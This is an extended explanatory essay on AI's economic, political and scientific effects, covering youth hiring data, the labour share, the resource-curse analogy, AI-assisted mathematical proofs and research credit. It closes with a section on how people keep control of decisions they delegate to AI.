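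Job losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, which would explain why beginners lose work first. Base pay has changed by almost the same amount in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. If AI has lowered the market value of young people's work, the effect has mainly been fewer jobs rather than lower pay.

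Other causes could explain much of this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to nine. The pandemic, independently of AI, may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their employment of young people has fallen by about 30 points relative to other occupations since mid-2020, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

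Remote work is another possible explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the occupations it affects most are often ones that people can do from home. An employer may hesitate to hire a beginner when nobody is in the office to train them. They use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15, and they think the results may differ because the two studies used different data.

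The payroll sample also contains too many large firms to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about two in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The study is good evidence that young people are finding it harder to start these careers at large firms, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole or about how much of the change AI has caused.

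### Hiring in France and Canada

In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern by combining administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of companies' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The shortfall in the exposed occupations is about 75,000 hires a year.

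But young people were also leaving these jobs less often. Departures from permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. A firm that loses 20 of its 100 employees each year has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it can hire a quarter fewer people without shrinking. This may explain most of the fall in hiring in France, because total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. People may be staying in their jobs because they fear AI, or because the economy is weak.

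Canada also offers some evidence against a large effect. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI.

Young Canadians have nevertheless had more trouble finding work since early 2023. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. The problem is greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where AI can't yet do much of the job, so something other than AI must explain much of the decline in hiring.

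Still, Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people have had more and more trouble getting work in occupations exposed to AI. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at about the same rate. The researchers warn that this does not prove that AI is the only cause, and the comparison also spans the pandemic. In all three countries, though, the change is in hiring rather than dismissals. AI might begin to replace people this way, but newcomers would also struggle in any economy where employers were cautious and few people changed jobs.

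### The falling American labour share

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate measure of labor's share was also at a record low in the second quarter (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

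Labour's share of income can fall even while pay rises. If pay rises by 4% in a year when total income rises by 6%, a labour share of 50.6% drops to 49.6%. Something like this seems to have happened, since Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to a productivity boom in which output grew faster than wages.

That is what Restrepo's model predicts, but it also fits several older explanations. The American labour share has gradually fallen since about 1970, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker trade unions and the dominance of a few large companies. The AI boom could also reduce the share without replacing any workers, because chip makers are earning enormous profits. Labour's share is still almost half, far from zero.

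### Oil income and AI income

At the end of the work, Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the world of his model nobody would miss them. His title comes from this comparison. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who are no longer needed would also lose political influence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series that compares income from AI to income from oil.

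Rulers in some rentier states, which depend on oil income, neglect the population, a problem political scientists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. They also predict that companies will replace their most junior staff first and then work upwards. Payroll data on young Americans fit this prediction, but also fit other explanations.

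The political scientist Michael Ross tested the oil part of the argument in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income and other factors, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits Drago and Laine's argument quite well, because a government usually needs far more people to grow coffee than to pump oil.

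Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth may not move people into the industrial and office jobs that help them organise. AI could easily have the first two effects. The third might be worse, because AI could eliminate such jobs where they already exist.

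Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing different countries can't separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences. If a kingdom was authoritarian for centuries before anyone found oil there, its lack of democracy today is weak evidence that oil prevents democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800 for some of them. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy slightly.

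Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves, and in the data after about 1980 oil does appear to hinder democracy. If this is right, oil's political effect depends on who gets the income. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and democratic governments would have to pass laws to tax their profits, which gives voters an opportunity for influence that Saudi citizens never had. A government that owned its country's AI outright would be much more like an oil state.

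The evidence on oil therefore supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. It suggests that rulers who already have independent incomes can use them to resist democracy, but not that a new source of income usually destroys a well-established democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This is more encouraging for people in the United States and Europe than for people in China.

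But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, pay taxes on their wages and serve in its army. Even the most oil-dependent dictator has to pay people for protection. AI might replace those people, so a fully automated state could be independent of its population in a way that no oil state has been, and there is no historical precedent for what would happen then.

Kuwait suggests that a government can go on supporting its citizens comfortably after it stops consulting them. Most Kuwaiti citizens who work are employed by the state, which relies on oil revenue, and foreigners do most of the other jobs. For decades Kuwaitis also elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but citizens kept their salaries and benefits. Kuwait is only one country, and its parliaments had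 often been deadlocked.

### Living on property and transfers

People don't need wages to live well. Retirees live on savings and pensions, and in an automated economy everyone might live on income from property and payments from the state. There would be enough money for this. In the example with $10,000 of output and $100 of wages, a 5% tax on the income from computing power would raise $495, nearly five times the wages.

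Most people could not rely on property alone, because they own too little. The poorer half of American households held about 2.5% of household wealth in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. They would need transfers, or a share of the new wealth before their wages disappeared. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

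Governments can easily cut transfer payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. Alaskans could vote and most had jobs, so they were in a much stronger position than people who depended entirely on such payments would be.

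Japan's samurai were in a weaker position. They received hereditary stipends, originally in return for military service, but in the 1870s a new government built an army of conscripts and no longer needed the samurai. The stipends took up roughly a third of the government's budget. In 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange the stipends for bonds that paid most of them much less, and inflation soon reduced the value of the bonds. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them.

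People who lose political power do not always lose their property. Britain's landed families lost most of their political influence in the twentieth century, and although death duties broke up many estates, a good number of the families are still rich. The law that protected a duke's land also protected shops and family homes, so a government that seized the land would have alarmed millions of other owners. Japan's samurai lacked this protection when they lost their stipends, because nobody else held them. Ordinary people's claims would probably be safest if they took the same legal form as those of the rich, so that a court could not cancel a pensioner's shares without putting a billionaire's at risk.

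This protection has limits. A government could tax shares without abolishing them, or a company could issue so many new ones that the old ones were worth very little. People can also lose property by selling it. When Russia privatised its state companies in 1992, it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money, and a small number of buyers ended up with valuable companies. A country that distributed shares in its data centres might need to forbid people to sell those shares.

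A constitution could guarantee the shares, forbid their sale and make the payments automatic. But someone would still have to enforce those rules decades later, against owners and officials who would gain from breaking them. If AI systems had replaced the workers who might strike and the police who might refuse to act, the safety of a pensioner's shares would depend on the people who controlled those systems, unless the systems would refuse unlawful orders.

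## What is left for human researchers when AI makes the discoveries

Some people would do research even if nobody paid them, so a secure income from an automated economy might suit them well. They might find, though, that AI had already answered their questions. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In some cases a person supplied the central plan, and in others people mainly studied the answer afterwards.

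Research involves choosing a question, finding an answer, checking it, understanding it and deciding what to do with it. A team looking for an antibiotic picks a bacterium, finds a molecule that kills it, repeats the experiment, works out how the molecule acts and decides whether to try it on patients. In mathematics, AI has taken over much of the finding and checking, but less of the choosing, understanding and deciding.

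### Who did what in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how wrong such predictions can be. The limit is about 550 for a million, and the hypothesis also gives limits for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

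Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the full-scale version. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof imitates an older argument about a related problem, but that argument uses a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of replacing this property with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent ones.

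People did less to find the exponent of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to run AI models. With the schoolbook method, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for which the work grows as n^2.25 for very large n-by-n matrices, so doubling their size multiplies the work by only about 4.8. In November, it released a proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have multiplied the work by four.

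People contributed mostly after the method appeared. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the October result. Three other mathematicians extended it to other number systems and showed that this kind of argument could not produce a faster method. By the end of October, Shpilka had also written an exposition with an explicit algorithm, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026).

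Google DeepMind's result in December concerned number systems in which a number can factorise in more than one way. Among the whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3. If the square root of −5 is allowed too, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class group should occur. DeepMind proved one case, that a particular part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2 across a large family of number systems. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the first discovery and the later advances.

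Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography have more practical importance. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. Some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a quantum attack on some highly structured lattices. The work needed for the attack grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed possible. Other papers in the collection strengthened the case for less structured lattices. Two weeks before publishing the results, Anthropic showed them to several cryptographers, who worked out what the attack meant for systems in use.

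It is harder to say who discovered the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September. The company said that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses and biologists use to edit genes. Nobody knew what the new system did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

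A similar dispute followed in September, after OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked whether private sessions in which he and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex had informed the company's work, according to Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily settle either dispute, because the companies hold the records. A researcher who uses an AI company's product to develop an idea may also be sharing it with a competitor.

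### Choosing questions and finding answers

In pure mathematics, AI now finds answers on a scale that people can't match. Shepherd reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for the successful Navier–Stokes attempt and had a proposed solution after 88 hours. In October the company released 706 significant results on one day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The change has also been quick. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that nobody had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself.

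The enzyme system shows why biology is different. The agents could search databases in less than a day, but learning what the system does takes experiments with living cells, and greater intelligence doesn't make bacteria grow faster. AI can suggest better experiments and robots can run more of them, so the delay may shrink, but it is unlikely to disappear.

People still choose most of the big questions, though they chose many of them long ago. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis 160 years after Riemann's death. AI has begun to choose smaller questions while working on the big ones. In the Navier–Stokes effort, groups of agents tried different variants of the problem and passed useful results to one another. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result that nobody had asked for. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write the result up as a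 paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

A system that can answer hundreds of questions using few resources can also pose thousands and keep the ones with interesting answers. Mathematicians might then lose their advantage in choosing which questions to study, unless "interesting" means interesting to them. In medicine, the choice also depends on whose needs matter most, and greater intelligence doesn't settle that, as with the economic planner.

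### Proof without understanding

Computers can now check mathematical proofs more thoroughly than people can. In Lean, the program that checked most of these results, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then tests each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the basic assumptions of mathematics, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

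Writing proofs as code that a computer can check used to take people a great deal of work. After Leonardo de Moura released Lean, a tool for writing such proofs, in 2013, only one other person added code to it for several years, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). AI now writes the code for these proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that Anthropic had just formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem and that hardly anyone had noticed.

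Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers compiled it and ran it through several checkers, including some that other people had written independently. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. AI also helped with the checking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run one of the main sets of tests, as his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records.

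People still had to check that the theorem in the computer was the one Riemann had in mind. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that formalising a proof doesn't remove the need for this check. In Lean's library, for instance, a number divided by zero equals zero, which is convenient for programmers but can make a careless statement mean something its author never intended. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already examined the definition, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

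A correct proof may still explain very little. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4 × 4. One proof uses algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 is (n + 1)², so the pattern never stops. Another proof uses a drawing. It starts with one dot, puts three more around it in an L shape to make a two-by-two square, and then adds five more to make a three-by-three square. Each odd number is exactly the number of dots needed to turn one square into the next. Both arguments establish the theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean would treat them alike, but for many people only the drawing shows why the theorem is true.

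The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such drawing yet. Its Lean code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said the version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the figure at about 60,000. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the code was the only reason to take Alpöge's outline seriously.

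Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand the theorem, not only to know that it was true. That wish is stronger with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians already believed it and valued a proof largely for the new mathematics it would require. Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, expected it to need either a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two existing areas. The proof may contain such a discovery, but nobody can yet say what it is.

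Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and AI will probably do much of the simplifying. The exposition of the matrix result took only weeks. Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from systems that far outperform them. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. All four then solved more positions that depended on those ideas. But they were learning to choose better moves in positions that fit on one board, not to follow a 60,000-page argument.

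AI could explain a proof, but people have to understand it for themselves, just as nobody can learn Spanish on someone else's behalf. This protects a role for human mathematicians only if people still want to understand. Alessandro Maria Masullo has spent more than a decade writing a separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is over 900 pages long, and he says it has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, the proof will no longer be needed to show that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians might still prefer to read it.

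### Deciding what to use

People still make most of the decisions about what to do with AI's discoveries. In July, Anthropic used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the system from the US government's selection process (The Hacker News, 2026), a decision Claude had no authority to make.

The lattice results required more judgement. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack on the current American standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group also expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could manage, and combine systems based on different mathematics. Delay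 would have left them with older encryption that a quantum computer could break much more easily. A proof of how quickly an attack's running time grows does not determine how much inconvenience a bank should accept to guard against a better attack.

Deciding whether to use a discovery doesn't always require understanding it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors could prescribe it in the meantime because they could see that it worked. If AI finds a drug in a way nobody can follow, a trial can still show whether patients recover. The trial can't show whether a better drug was available, or how the new one will affect people unlike those in the trial. Human understanding helps with both, although a superintelligence might help more.

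### How researchers judge one another

Journals, conferences and universities have long treated a proof as evidence that its author understands something difficult, but that inference no longer works. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules it is trying for 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

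The previous two STOC conferences each received about 800 submissions. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November, despite the submission limit. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need almost 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400. AI can help check the arguments, but reviewers also have to judge which results deserve other people's attention, which has not doubled along with the submissions.

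The videos may work better than they sound. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people thought they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, until they tried to explain them. An author preparing a STOC video may likewise notice gaps in their own understanding before the reviewers do. An author could still memorise an explanation that AI had written, so a live conversation would be a better test.

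Some theory faculty want to change hiring as well. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes their proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. An applicant with forty AI-assisted papers would then have no advantage over one with three. Committees would be judging the person more than the output. This makes sense if a university wants someone who can teach and choose good problems, but it is less clear why a university that only wants theorems should hire a person.

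Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to reserve credit and responsibility for people. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI signs its recent mathematical papers with its company name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand.

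David Holmes, who helped to write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. AI can do some of this, which creates awkward cases, such as a person who understands an AI's proof perfectly but contributed nothing to finding it. Computational Complexity describes mathematicians using a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to show they were first to prove a theorem before they have written an explanation that anyone can read.

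Experts disagree about how much of their own subject AI will leave for human researchers. P versus NP, the central open problem in theoretical computer science, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in. Nearly all experts believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. After a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November 2026 that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof was not far away. Lance Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he kept to his old prediction that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

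### The effect on science as a whole

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers. The best evidence on other sciences is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

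Science as a whole became slightly narrower. Hao and colleagues mapped papers by content and found that research using AI covered 4.63% less ground than other research. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work also cited one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, where it helps them most. A biologist choosing between a well-recorded protein and an obscure soil fungus has good career reasons to choose the protein, but if thousands of others do the same, scientists will learn little about the fungus.

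The career advantages don't prove that AI caused the success. Productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, since they have more money, larger teams and colleagues who can program. The narrowing is also small, and most of the papers predate AI agents that can run long projects. Those agents could narrow research further by producing still more work on popular topics. They could also make it easier to study the fungus, since nobody's career would depend on the result. The study shows that individual scientists can gain from a tool while their field becomes less varied, but it can't show which effect agents will have.

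In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could lead to science in which people "produce more but understand less", and that scientists might not notice. Scientists could think they understand a phenomenon because an AI predicts it accurately. They could believe they were exploring every hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test. They could also treat AI as neutral, although its output reflects the views of its designers and those in its training data.

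This was an argument about risks, not a measurement of them, but the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found fits the second illusion fairly well. The Riemann proof produced hardly any illusion, because mathematicians could see at once that they didn't understand its 17 million lines of uncommented code. The danger seems greater when AI gives a short, fluent explanation that leaves out the parts people would find hard. As AI gets better at explaining its discoveries, more people will understand them, but more will also wrongly think they do.

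### Whether inquiry is worthwhile if nobody needs it

Ted Chiang's *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a short story published in *Nature* in 2000, imagines the end of human discovery in the form of a journal editorial. "Metahumans", people with enormously enhanced minds, now make all the discoveries, and no one has submitted original human research to the journal for 25 years. Some human scientists have left the profession. Others interpret what the metahumans publish, study how their inventions work, or observe their laboratories from a distance. The editorial defends this work because it adds to human knowledge and people may notice uses for a discovery that matter to them but not to metahumans.

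The people writing expositions of OpenAI's matrix result already do something like this, but they can ask an AI to explain. Chiang's metahumans had little interest in being understood, whereas an aligned AI would patiently explain its work. That would make interpretation easier and perhaps less necessary, since readers could ask the AI directly.

Research might still be worth doing as an achievement. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is something difficult that a person brings about competently, and that it can have value even if the result is useless. On this view, a mathematician who re-proved an old theorem without help would have achieved something. Bradford ties competence to how well people understand what they are doing. Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work, but he could not explain large parts of the proof. He achieved a good deal, though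 less than someone who had found and understood the whole argument.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a scientist in a utopia where computers already hold every answer. The scientist can keep investigating if he refuses to look the answers up, as people do with crosswords. His research is then a game, which Suits defined as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Suits thought games could be the best part of life, but the book's main character fears that many people could not bear to learn that their life's work had been a game.

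Nick Bostrom takes up the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a world where technology has solved all practical problems. In what he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work but still have practical reasons to do other things, such as exercising to stay healthy. In deep redundancy, technology provides even those benefits without effort. A pill could replace exercise, and a device might put knowledge straight into the brain, which would make studying an unnecessarily slow way to learn.

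Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes. They could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, such as proving a theorem unaided, or find purpose in relationships and traditions where it matters who does something. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, notes that Pagano earned his doctorate under Lenstra, whose name the conjecture carries. A student might want to prove a teacher's conjecture personally, and a machine that proved the conjecture first would not satisfy that wish. But it could take away the chance to be the first to know, which is what many researchers enjoy most.

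### Chess and public money

Chess suggests that people can enjoy an activity long after machines surpass them. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Magnus Carlsen's rating has since reached 2882, the highest of any human player, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on a separate scale. If the scales were comparable, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games. Yet Chess.com has more than 200 million registered accounts, and spectators prefer to watch people, whose mistakes make the games exciting. Players have also improved by training with the programs.

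Some people adapt less happily. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to a DeepMind program in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Players who start out knowing that machines are better may mind less, and the same may be true of mathematicians born in 2030.

The comparison with chess works reasonably well for someone who does mathematics at home, but badly for publicly funded science, because taxpayers mostly pay for results. Chess players can ban computers from a tournament without hurting anyone. If a cancer institute banned AI so that its researchers could enjoy finding a treatment themselves, patients would die waiting. Chess also has paying spectators, and few people would pay to watch laboratory work.

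Governments could fund human inquiry for its own sake, as they fund the arts, but probably with much less money than research receives now. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has a budget of about £9 billion a year. Arts Council England spends roughly £450 million a year on the theatres, museums and other organisations it regularly supports. Although the Arts Council covers only England, the gap roughly indicates how much more governments will pay for useful knowledge than for culture.

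A country might still want to train some scientists who could judge what AI recommends, or carry on if the systems failed. That would justify paying people to understand discoveries even if they made none, but it would justify far fewer researchers than there are now, most of whom expect to find something out.

Number theorists could continue as amateurs, but particle physicists need equipment that no amateur can afford. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. If AI designed its experiments and interpreted the data, governments might still fund it for the discoveries. Physicists could read about the results, ask the AI questions and perhaps understand the universe better than any physicist does today, but they would not have made any of the discoveries themselves.

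## Whether people stay in charge of decisions they delegate to AI

A government that left particle physics to AI could later reverse that choice, and most voters would hardly notice. Reversal is harder once AI decides who receives a benefit or a prescription, because people need those decisions every day. People therefore need more than a legal right to overrule AI if they are to be able to take back the decisions they delegate to it.

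### What taking a decision back requires

Suppose a town lets an AI allocate its vacant council flats. To stay in charge, the housing officers need to see more than the names of successful applicants, or they won't discover that the AI keeps passing over people with disabilities. They also need time to step in before the wrong family gets the keys, and enough competence to tell a bad allocation from one that merely looks odd. The law and the contract with the supplier must both let them overrule the AI. Finally, they need staff and records good enough to allocate the next flat by hand.

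A town could have four of these and still be unable to take back the decision. Its officers might know that the AI is unfair and have every right to switch it off, but if the last person who understood the waiting list has retired, they will probably leave it on.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that took back work it had delegated to AI. In 2024 the payments firm Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to deal with customers. If every firm had automated the same work ten years earlier, there might have been nobody with those skills to hire.

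Chin and colleagues think debates about losing control of AI usually leave control undefined. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, the town would have to meet four conditions. It must be able to change its goals, for example by deciding that overcrowding matters more than time on the waiting list. It must have a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. It must be able to cope with whatever happens, and do so quickly enough, since a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm. And the people and systems it relies on must pursue compatible goals, which they won't if managers reward officers for closing cases quickly.

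By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court, the judges can no longer do their job, even though nothing has replaced them. People can also keep control without making every decision, as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock. The definition doesn't specify how much reliability is enough, so two councillors could accept it and still disagree about whether the town is in control, but it is more useful for finding out what the town lacks.

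### Seventy-two seconds per decision

Lack of time is often the first obstacle to reviewing an AI's recommendations. An official who has to approve 400 of them in an eight-hour day, working without a break, has 72 seconds for each. In that time, the official can check that the name matches the file but can't read a medical report.

Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes and eight of the 400 recommendations are wrong. The official could check 40 in an eight-hour day. If they chose those 40 at random and never missed a mistake, they would find fewer than one of the eight mistakes a day on average. Checking all 400 would take ten officials, and the office may have bought the AI to avoid employing that many.

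A second AI could help by picking out the 40 most doubtful cases. If these included six of the eight mistakes, the official would find six a day, far more than random checks would find. But the official would miss the other two and couldn't tell how many the second AI had overlooked. A careful office would therefore keep a few checks random, even though most of them would find nothing.

An accurate AI also makes it harder to stay alert. In this example, an official who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time and finishes sooner.

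### Why rules that require oversight often fail

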